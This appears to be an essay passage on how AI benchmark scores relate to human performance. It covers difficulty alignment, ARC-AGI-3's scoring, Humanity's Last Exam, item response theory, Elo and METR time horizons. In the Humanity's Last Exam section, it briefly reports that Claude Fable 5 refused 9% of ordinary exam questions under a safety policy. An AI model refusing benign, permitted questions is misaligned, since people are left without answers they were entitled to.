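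Results also depend on whether researchers pool models. *FriendBench* (2026) is a test of guessing how well two people know each other. Pooled results from 26 models agreed strongly with people on which audio recordings were hard, but only marginally for text. Individual models showed this pattern much less clearly.

#### Whether agreement fades as models improve

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that difficulty for humans and difficulty for models diverge as reasoning improves. With more reasoning, the length of a model's working tracked human difficulty more closely but predicted the model's own failures less well. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) measures human difficulty using official nationwide error rates from a Korean university entrance exam. It found that extra reasoning changed which items models solved as well as how many, and that agreement with human difficulty depended on the model's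 capability.

Some of the apparent drift could be a ceiling effect. A model that solves nearly everything has little room to do better on easy items than on hard ones. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) gives enough detail to check this. Each of its 200 test puzzles has three clues to one Dutch word, such as *advocaat*, which is a lawyer, a drink and the surname of a football coach. Three people attempted each puzzle. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, compares a model's odds of success (successes divided by failures) on the puzzles that all three people solved with its odds on those that nobody solved.

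| Model | Solved by no person (43 puzzles) | Solved by all three (57 puzzles) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 55.8% | 4.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 78.9% | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum reasoning | 63.2% | 93.3% | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 95.3% | 7.7 |

The gap in percentage points falls by about half between GPT-4.1 and Sol, from 47.5 to 22.8, but the odds ratio barely changes. More than half of Sol's errors are on the 43 puzzles that nobody solved, which make up about a fifth of the test. The ratios are rough because there are so few puzzles and only three attempts at each. Still, on this test, how hard a puzzle is for people predicts the failures of a much stronger model about as well as it predicted those of GPT-4.1.

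#### Easy items that models still miss

Some recorded failures on easy items come from faulty questions or answer keys. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed wrong labels and ambiguous questions from older benchmarks and found that they had caused more than half of the recorded errors on most of these benchmarks. On one benchmark, the average number of errors per model fell from 56.2 to 9.9. Almost every model still made genuine mistakes on almost every cleaned benchmark. These results are from early 2025, and current models may have less trouble with such simple questions.

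Other gaps between people and models are too large to attribute to labels. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of people found "loll" and "illicit", but models missed each word 98% of the time. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual items, which included counting faces and counting connected shapes. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. A human difficulty scale would rate almost all of these items among the easiest.

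### Which premise gives way

The evidence on difficulty weakens the third premise. Machines need not share human regularities, but language models do share some. The two studies above that report correlations with people's actual success rates found 0.38 and 0.67, which means human difficulty accounts for about 14% and 45% of the variation in difficulty for models. A user who expects a model to fail more often on harder questions will usually be right on average but badly wrong about some kinds of item.

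Even a high correlation would not establish measurement invariance, which requires each item to be equally hard for people and machines of the same ability. Even when only models are tested, items don't reliably stay equally hard from one language to another. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that, after a correction for overall shifts, 48% of the items tested in a multilingual set of mathematics problems differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions, as did 32% of those tested in MMLU.

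The same items can be difficult for people and machines even if they solve them in different ways. For example, a sum with more carries takes more steps for anything that adds digit by digit, whether a person or a very simple program. The second premise is about how abilities correlate, so testing it would require giving the same varied tests to many people and many models.

The conclusion therefore holds, but how much it matters depends on how people use the score. Showing that a model answers graduate-level chemistry questions correctly takes only good questions and a correct answer key, not a theory of the human mind. But anyone who infers from a bar exam pass that a model can do a lawyer's work assumes that skills which occur together in lawyers also occur together in the model. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had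 made up. The bar exam has little reason to test whether candidates invent cases, since people who know enough law to pass rarely do.

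## What a score means at and above human performance

If a test measures the same ability in people and machines, and a system outscores the people, how well we can tell the size of its lead depends on how far above the human score the test can measure. Hernández-Orallo sorts tasks into four cases on this basis: ceiling, projectional, transitional and universal.

### The four cases

In the ceiling case, nothing can lie above human performance, because people supply the right answers or because the task is to be like a person. The Turing test is the clearest example, and generating realistic human voices is another. Hernández-Orallo also mentions an experiment in which human judges tried to distinguish news articles by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, from articles by people, and were right 52% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, so a later model could improve on GPT-3 by only two percentage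 points on this test, however well it wrote. If accuracy fell to 40%, the judges would be mistaking the machine's articles for human ones more often than not, because they had a wrong idea of how people write rather than because the articles were more human than human ones.

In the projectional case, the score continues past the human level, but its size means nothing. Hybrid Reward Architecture reached the maximum score of 999,990 points in the arcade game Pac-Man, about 64 times the estimated human average of 15,693 and 3.8 times the estimated human best of 266,330. Hernández-Orallo calls such ratios meaningless because the scales of game scores are arbitrary.

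The same three scores can be compared by subtraction or division, and the choice determines whether the machine is further above the best human than the best human is above the average. The machine's lead is larger by subtraction, at 733,660 points compared with 250,637. It is smaller by division, because the machine has only 3.8 times the best human's score, while the best human has 17 times the average. The rules of Pac-Man give no reason to prefer either method.

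Games can also magnify small differences in skill. In a hypothetical game that ends the first time a player fails to clear a board, a player with a 90% chance of clearing each board will clear nine on average, and a player with a 97.5% chance will clear 39. The second player scores more than four times as much with only a 7.5 percentage point better chance on each board. A higher score is still evidence of better play, but the size of the lead doesn't measure the difference in skill. In Pac-Man, all perfect systems tie at 999,990, so the score can't rank them.

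Transitional tasks are ones that designers can make harder once systems match human performance. For example, they can blur or rotate ImageNet photographs, add noise, lower the contrast, or build artificial scenes with more objects that look more alike. Each kind of change needs its own score, because a system may handle blur but not rotation. Designers still know the correct answer, such as that a photograph shows a komondor, even after blurring it so heavily that no person can tell. The test can therefore continue past the human limit, until the picture holds too little information for any person or system to identify the dog. By then it measures resistance to blur, which may not be what people meant by better vision.

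A universal task has several dimensions and a non-human source of right answers from the start. Brain cancer diagnosis is an example because the patient's health over the next five years shows whether the diagnosis was right. Researchers can work out what makes a case hard, then place every AI system and physician in a space with those factors as its dimensions.

Even here, a score of 100% may be impossible. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 30 of them later develop cancer. Without more information about the patients, no system can do better than predicting "no" for all of them, which is right 70% of the time. Treatment can also make a correct prediction look wrong. If a correct warning leads to treatment that prevents the cancer, the warning will be scored as a false alarm at the five-year follow-up.

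### Translation, driving and disputed labels

Hernández-Orallo finds it hard to conceive of judging machine translation without humans as the reference, but those humans can be translators or readers, and the choice determines whether human performance is the ceiling. If designers score a translation by its similarity to a professional's, nothing can score higher than a copy of the professional's version. If they score it by its effect on readers, a system could beat every professional, for instance by finding a pun that works where they had given up. The limit is then a translation with the same effect as the original, and human translators probably fall well short of it, especially with poetry.

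Hernández-Orallo considers it absurd to aim for cars that drive like an average human when we can measure accident rates, efficiency and pollution. Those measures make driving a universal task. Halving the number of accidents per million kilometres means the same thing whether a human or a machine is driving, so the ratio is meaningful in a way that ratios of Pac-Man scores are not. Driving also needs several measures, because a car that is never driven causes no accidents or pollution. One part of good driving still depends on people, though. Cyclists guess from a car's movements whether it will give way, so a car that is safe but unpredictable to cyclists is not driving well.

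A system can beat humans at a ceiling task when people disagree about the image labels. Suppose six out of ten people call a photograph a bagel and four call it dough. A system that answers "bagel" agrees with 60% of people, and no other answer does better. Two people picked at random from a large population with these opinions agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The system therefore beats the typical person by predicting the most common label, without seeing anything that person missed. Hernández-Orallo asks what superhuman vision could mean if systems can outscore people only where the average person errs on images that other people labelled.

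A different answer key would change that. He points out that researchers could identify a bird's species by a DNA test rather than from its picture. A system could then outperform every birdwatcher on the same photographs. The four cases therefore classify benchmarks better than they classify tasks, since the same task can belong to different cases depending on where the answers come from and how designers compute the score.

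### Set, solve, replace

When a benchmark saturates near the human level, its designers usually replace it instead of making harder variants. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the ARC-AGI series, does this on principle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, says the series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level general intelligence, and calls this gap a moving target that makes new versions necessary. Such tests begin with high human scores and low AI scores, and no longer serve their purpose once AI scores reach the human level.

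ARC-AGI-1 came out in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20%, using a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024, the best competition score was 53.5%, from a system that continued to train during the test. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grids but requires longer chains of reasoning, and people need about 300 seconds per puzzle. The winning team that year scored 24%. Prizewinners have to publish their solutions, so these figures leave out the large commercial models.

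The foundation thinks those models have an unfair advantage on both versions because their developers, deliberately or not, trained them on so many similar puzzles that they hardly need to adapt to new ones. Its evidence includes a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to the number 3 as green and to 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC.

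For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation replaced the puzzles with games whose rules and goals players have to discover. At release in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. The top score had come close to the maximum in less than six months, whereas ARC-AGI-1 had lasted about five years.

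### How ARC-AGI-3 uses human play

To set the scale, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game. It considered only games that at least two of them completed from start to finish. For each level of a game, it ranks the people who completed that level by the number of actions they took. The human baseline, h, is the middle person's number, or the higher of the two middle numbers if the group is even. A system that completes the level in a actions gets the score

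S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A system that needs as many actions as the baseline scores 1, or 100%. One that needs twice as many scores only 25%, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, because the ratio is squared. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the last level is worth a third of the total. A system that completes every level can score at most 100% for the game, and the final score is the average over all games.

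Here are three invented systems that complete all five levels:

| Actions on levels 1–4 | Actions on level 5 | Score for the game |
|---|---|---|
| Same as baseline | Same as baseline | 100% |
| Half the baseline | Half the baseline | 132%, reduced to 100% |
| Half the baseline | Twice the baseline | 96.5% |

The total can't show that the second system is better than the first. The third system is slow on the hardest level but nearly matches the other two because it earns extra credit on the easier ones. Its score is uncertain because *ARC-AGI-3* gives the maximum for a level as 115% in its text, but its formula squares 1.15, which gives 132%. With a maximum of 115%, the third system would get 85%.

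Of the four cases, the published score falls under ceilings because it is capped at 100% and people must be able to solve every game. The games themselves don't impose this ceiling. The game software determines whether a player has won, and a system can win in fewer actions than any person. Designers could also add levels that nobody in the human sample would finish.

The foundation limits the credit on each level because a single level could otherwise dominate the average for the game, for example if people need 20 actions and a system finds a loophole that takes two. Removing the limits wouldn't produce a good measure of superhuman play either. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting and with its reasoning preserved between requests, used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline on average. Without limits, a level completed with that reduction would score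 429%, which is as hard to interpret as 3.8 times the best Pac-Man score and harder to understand than the action count.

The foundation also estimates a non-human reference for each game, the fewest actions needed by a player who already knows the rules. A newcomer needs some actions to learn the rules, so a system that matched this number on its first attempt would probably have been lucky or have seen the game before. The ideal reference would be the fewest actions a perfect learner would need to discover the rules and win, but this would be much harder to calculate.

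### The average person scores 48%

The claim that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games means that at least two out of ten people completed each game, not that people score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records of play that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. People who give up miss the later levels, which carry the most weight, and for people slower than the baseline, credit falls with the square of their pace. Someone could therefore score 100% by finishing every level of every game at the pace of a median finisher, but few people do that.

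On the same public games, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. When the model could keep its reasoning and summarise long histories, it scored 38.3%. That is far below 100% but only ten points below the estimated score of the average human tester. OpenAI has an interest in a low human estimate, but the scoring rules make one well below 100% plausible. The estimate doesn't apply to GPT-6 Astra's scores, because those come from a private set of harder games.

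Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated also depends on the harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement claims that the model "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize tested the model at six reasoning settings, from none to maximum. With the harness that preserves the model's reasoning, all six scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, and the third-highest setting beat the highest. Such differences are weak evidence of which setting is better. With the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so that version of the test could still measure improvement.

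As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* notes, the score also does not count the thinking players do between moves. GPT-6 Astra's run at the highest setting used fewer actions than people did, but it cost $17,332 for 55 private games, or about $315 per game. Human testers cost about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, and ARC Prize estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

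The foundation chose to count actions because they show how much experience a player needs to learn a game. Before the launch, it expected that even AI able to finish the games would still need more actions than people. GPT-6 Astra proved that expectation wrong, so the comparison with the human baseline revealed something real about how well the model learns this kind of game.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 does not show that it performs at human level in general. ARC Prize does not claim that the model is a general intelligence, and notes that the benchmark's games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. Such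 mixed results are consistent with a *Science* article described in CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test*. The article proposes judging whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, instead of placing it on a ladder that leads to "superhuman".

### Humanity's Last Exam and its successors

Humanity's Last Exam has a different kind of human ceiling. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in January 2025. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the journal article about the exam, explains that language models had passed 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, which left too little room to measure the best models. Specialists around the world wrote the exam's 2,500 questions, which cover dozens of subjects. According to Artificial Analysis, each question has a known, unambiguous solution that is easy to verify but hard to find quickly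 online.

Nobody is a specialist in dozens of subjects, so even an outstanding scholar would probably get most of the exam wrong. A perfect score would take the combined knowledge of everyone who wrote it. "Human level" could therefore mean almost anything between one expert's score and 100%, and a system that scores 50% may be far above every individual and still well below the group. Unlike a label for irony, most of the answers don't depend on human opinion. The exam is still limited by what its writers knew, because they included only questions they could answer, and any errors in their answer key make even 100% a doubtful target.

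Models did poorly on the exam when it came out. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, gives 56.8% for Claude Mythos Preview without tools and 64.7% with tools such as web search. In June 2026, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that Claude Fable 5 had scored 53%, the highest score in the tests run by Artificial Analysis. The model had refused to answer 9% of the questions. If the refusals counted as wrong answers, it got about 58% of the rest right, and it fell short of 100% partly because of Anthropic's safety policy rather than a lack of knowledge.

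These scores are far from the top, yet Artificial Analysis already treats the exam as a legacy test. According to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, OpenAI's main charts for the November launch of GPT-6.2 Astra covered nine benchmarks, including Agents' Last Exam but not Humanity's Last Exam or ARC-AGI. Companies choose the charts that suit them, so this is weak evidence that the older tests have stopped being useful. But it does show that a benchmark can lose prominence before any system has solved it.

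Another way to measure models after they saturate a benchmark is to keep the items easy but mark them more strictly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 prompts that people find straightforward, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and grouped them in families of four related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. When a model had to be right consistently, over repeated attempts and related versions, the scores of the same five spread out to between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%.

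Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. People make mistakes too, so a fair human reference for this test would be their own record over repeated attempts. Reliability on easy items matters a great deal to users, but it doesn't measure how hard a problem the model could solve.

The ARC Prize Foundation is considering harder problems for its next benchmarks, including open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Its old method would be difficult to apply to these problems, because ten members of the public with half an hour each can't establish that such a task is solvable.

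## Measuring difficulty by who succeeds and how long people take

Unlike a benchmark score, which stops at 100%, a scale of difficulty needs no upper limit, so it can place a system's ability beyond the point where every person fails. Researchers mostly build such scales from records of which test-takers solve which items, or of how long people take. The type of scale determines what researchers can do with the numbers.

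### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. They give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them, which could be a metre or a lap. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which the step from 10° to 20° is as large as the step from 20° to 30°, but 20° is not twice as hot as 10° because zero is only the point at which water freezes. Seconds form a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so 20 seconds is twice as long as 10.

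*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) describes measurement as a mapping from relations in the world, such as one system being at least as capable as another, to relations between numbers. If the mapping preserves only the order, we can tell from the numbers which system is more capable, but not by how much. Perrier complains that AI evaluation rarely engages with this theory, although the tools engineers use to analyse reliability and risk need variables of a known scale type.

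The percentage of items solved is a ratio scale for items solved, since 60 items are twice as many as 30. For ability it is ordinal at best. Suppose a company releases one system a year. The first solves every easy item and nothing else, the second also solves the medium items, and the third solves everything. Here are their scores on two tests of 100 items:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | First system | Second system | Third system |
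|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| Test 2 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 10% | 70% | 100% |

The same systems' progress sped up on Test 1, from a gain of 10 points to a gain of 30, but slowed down on Test 2, from a gain of 60 points to a gain of 30. Only the order of the systems is the same on both tests. When a test mixes several abilities, a different mix of items can change even that order, as it could with the animals and objects in ImageNet.

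### The "no good y-axis" argument

Showing that AI progress is accelerating requires plotting capability over time on a scale where equal steps represent equal amounts of improvement. According to the "no good y-axis" argument, nobody has such a scale.

Inferring capability from a score takes two steps, from the score to what the test measures and from that to what people care about. Both steps usually preserve rank order, so a system that scores higher on a good mathematics test is probably better at mathematics. They preserve the size of differences only if both relationships are nearly exact. For example, running speed has a ratio scale, and faster footballers are generally better, but running 10% faster doesn't make anyone 10% better at football.

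If we know only how systems rank, we don't know the shape of the curve of capability over time. Suppose four systems released a year apart score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on some scale. The base-2 logarithms of these scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which keep the same order but turn exponential growth into a straight line. Unless there is a reason to prefer one set of numbers, we can't conclude from the results that capability is growing exponentially, that progress has nearly stopped, or that the latest release improved twice as much as the one before.

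We can still make many claims, such as that a system outperforms its predecessor or that self-driving cars have halved their accident rate. We can also still measure time lags. If a cheap model today matches the best model of nine months ago, the lag is nine months however the vertical axis is labelled.

### Item response theory

Item response theory is the standard way for psychologists to get more than an order out of right and wrong answers. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a test-taker solves an item is

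P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters, along with *a*, the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply success depends on the gap:

| Ability minus difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success when a = 1 | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Success when a = 2 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Researchers don't know the abilities or difficulties in advance, so they estimate both from a table of who solved which items. A program adjusts the values for every test-taker and item until they make the observed results as probable as possible. Not everyone has to take every item. Two systems that took different tests can be placed on the same scale if enough other systems took both.

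#### Zero and unit are conventions

If a system has ability 2 and an item has difficulty 1 and discrimination 1, the gap between ability and difficulty is 1 and the chance of success is 73%. Multiplying ability and difficulty by 10 and adding 100 gives 120 and 110, and dividing the discrimination by 10 gives 0.1. The formula then multiplies 0.1 by a gap of 10, so the chance is still 73%. The same rescaling leaves every other prediction unchanged, so results can't show which scale is correct. Someone has to choose the zero and the unit, and one option is to anchor them in the human population.

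This looks like an interval scale, because the change keeps equal gaps equal. But the equal gaps come from the formula. With a discrimination of 1, another way to write it is

P(success) = A/(A + D)

where A is exp(ability) and D is exp(difficulty). The predictions are identical. Abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so steady progress in one version is exponential progress in the other. Item response theory gives a real unit for the odds of solving items, and a choice between two ways of writing it down. It can't settle which way tracks capability.

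#### An item that nobody has solved

Suppose systems with abilities 1, 2 and 3 all fail an item, again with a discrimination of 1. The chance of three failures would be 32% if the item's difficulty were 3, 82% if it were 5, and 99.9% if it were 10. The fit keeps improving as the difficulty rises, so the best estimate is infinite. The item might be slightly too hard for the best system, it might be impossible, or its answer key might be wrong.

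A system that solves everything has the same problem in reverse, since its best-fitting ability is infinite. In practice, researchers assume that extreme values are unlikely, which makes the estimate finite but heavily dependent on that assumption.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI applies this formula to whole benchmarks. It treats each benchmark as one item with a difficulty and a discrimination, and a model's score on the benchmark replaces the chance of success. On a benchmark with discrimination 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27% is 1 unit below, so the models are 3 units apart. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a value of 2.7 and now gives it 150 because it chose a new zero and unit for the scale.

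The index has no ceiling at human level. As old benchmarks saturate, harder ones can replace them, provided that some models have useful scores on both. Its weakness, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, is that its numbers correspond to nothing outside the tests, because it combines so many of them.

The index also corrects for the bunching of scores near 100%, but the correction depends on an assumed curve. With the logistic curve, going from 27% to 50% is one unit, and so is going from 88% to 95%. A curve derived from the normal distribution would make the second step about a fifth smaller, and ordinary benchmark data are rarely enough to tell which curve is right. The choice of curve alone wouldn't change the overall picture much.

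The choice of benchmarks could change it more. The index began to rise faster in 2024, around when the first reasoning models came out and benchmark designers produced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The models may have started improving faster, or the index may have started measuring more of what the new models were best at.

The same doubt applies to a claim that drew much attention in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a report by METR, which found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic had made roughly two years of historical progress in one year. The interval accounts for noise in the data, but not for the possibility that a unit near the top of the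 scale is a smaller improvement than a unit lower down. The figure supports the conclusion that Anthropic's models were pulling away from their predecessors faster than before on this set of benchmarks, but other evidence is needed to tell whether their capabilities were growing faster.

### Elo ratings

Chess players have a similar scale, on which the opponent takes the place of the item. A player's expected chance of winning is

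P(A wins) = 1/(1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

In the Elo rating system, a 200-point lead gives a player a 76% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1, or 91%. After each game, the loser's points go to the winner, with a larger transfer when the result is more surprising. Apart from the choice of unit, the formula for the chance of winning is the item response formula with the same discrimination for everyone.

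Ratings require only opponents, not human ones, so they can keep rising after people stop competing. Suppose one chess engine beats the best human at odds of 10 to 1, and a newer engine beats the first at the same odds. The newer engine's rating is 800 points above the human's, which implies odds of 100 to 1, even if the two never meet. A third engine can go higher by playing only the second. If no such chain linked the engines to human players, and no human ever won or drew against an engine, the gap between humans and engines would have no finite estimate, for the same reason that the unsolved item has none.

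Chess also shows where the method stops working. The best engines make so few mistakes that they would mostly draw from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers give them unbalanced openings to tell them apart. Two perfect players would have equal ratings, and no stronger opponent could exist. A rating also measures only the odds of winning. That is nearly all people mean by being good at chess, but they mean much more by being good at programming. A model whose code wins 999 out of 1,000 comparisons may be only slightly better each time.

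### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, measures difficulty by how long people take to complete a task, a unit that doesn't depend on the test. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's procedure has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours.
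2. The AI system attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the system's results, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty: log(P/(1 − P)) = α − β log₂(length).
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

This is item response theory with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the ability. Suppose a system has a horizon of two hours, and each halving of task length doubles its odds of success:

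| Task length | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes, and its 99% horizon would be only 73 seconds, far from most of the data. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would require many more very short tasks.

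To time its tasks, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They are new to the particular project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours for a freelancer than for someone who knows the code. The horizon measures task length by how long people take, and AI systems are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and results on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

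#### Current values

The first five values below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits the news site The Information.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
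| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | about a work week |

GPT-5 has a longer horizon here than in METR's explanation, probably because METR changed its set of tasks. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new set, and the new values were generally within the old confidence intervals.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a factor of 3.3 a year, and perhaps faster since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are around four months, a factor of 8 a year, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November 2026 update, a factor of 10.

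#### Why readings above 16 hours were unreliable

To locate the point where a system succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. A system that solved every task would have no finite horizon. The tasks available until autumn 2026 went up to about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Lee notes that the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. At the lower end, its horizon would have been shorter than the 6 hours estimated for GPT-5.2. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

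In November, the update by Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that these are "estimated to take humans far longer" than the old ones. They help to find the limits of the best systems, but they also make GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a work week depend more on estimates of how long people take and less on measured times.

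### How much the human times can bear

The human timings were less precise than they appear on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR couldn't obtain valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, and instead used a value supplied by an expert.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. Confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 up or down. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the time between doublings stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the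 doubling time. If METR's strongest people worked on the hardest tasks, those tasks would have taken the people who did the short ones longer, and the true horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

#### Equal doublings, unequal steps

Time is a ratio scale, but that doesn't make the time horizon a good y-axis for measuring ability. By Lee's figures, Claude Opus 4.6 added six hours to the previous record in about two months, as many hours as all earlier AI research had achieved. On a logarithmic axis, the same step is one doubling, after more than nine doublings between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2. Both descriptions are correct for task length, but neither shows how much ability improved.

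Nguyen and Fithian checked whether each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems and compared it with the time humans took. Over most of the range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of time, but between 2 and 30 minutes it hardly rose at all. A system whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. The curve they fitted to difficulty against the logarithm of time also predicted results on unseen tasks better than a straight line did, on all 12 of their measures.

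They also found that METR's horizons, on a logarithmic axis, almost exactly match the abilities from their item response analysis once both use the same zero and unit. The exponential growth in horizons and a steady rise in ability are therefore the same results on different scales. Measuring horizons in hours is still useful for deciding which jobs to hand over to AI, since people pay for work by the hour.

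#### An hour of what?

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects to using human time as a measure of difficulty at all. *The latest AI scaling graph* describes a METR task in which experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes to write code that matches payments across currencies and time zones. The specification is 3,000 words long and has many special cases. Another task might take as long because it needs one idea that is hard to find. There is no reason why the two tasks should be equally hard for a machine.

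Human time still predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks, but often doesn't on other tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding of a low correlation between the two for questions about videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a poor predictor across many kinds of office work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. The trends were similar but the horizons differed, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

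OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The 50% horizon on these tasks is therefore a few hours at most, compared with about a week on METR's. Success depended more on the kind of work than on its length, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code to run models for users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from data like these that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do. That is a fair criticism of how people read the chart. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so one would expect a shorter horizon on messier work.

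### Tasks that no person can finish

When nobody has finished a task, METR has no completion time to record and uses an expert's estimate instead. This is reasonable if the task's only difficulty is its length. A programmer who has built similar systems can estimate that a new one would take about three months, and someone could check by paying a programmer to build it. An estimate of 200 years is harder to interpret. No one can work on a task for 200 years, and a team of 200 might need much more than a year, or might never finish.

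More time may not help a person complete a task at all. Einstein took about eight years to get from his first ideas about gravity to general relativity, but an average physicist of the period might not have got there in 80. Nobody can identify the komondor in a heavily blurred photograph by staring at it for longer. The human time for such tasks is infinite, so METR's formula predicts that every system with a finite time horizon will fail. If a system does identify the dog, the task can't be placed on the scale.

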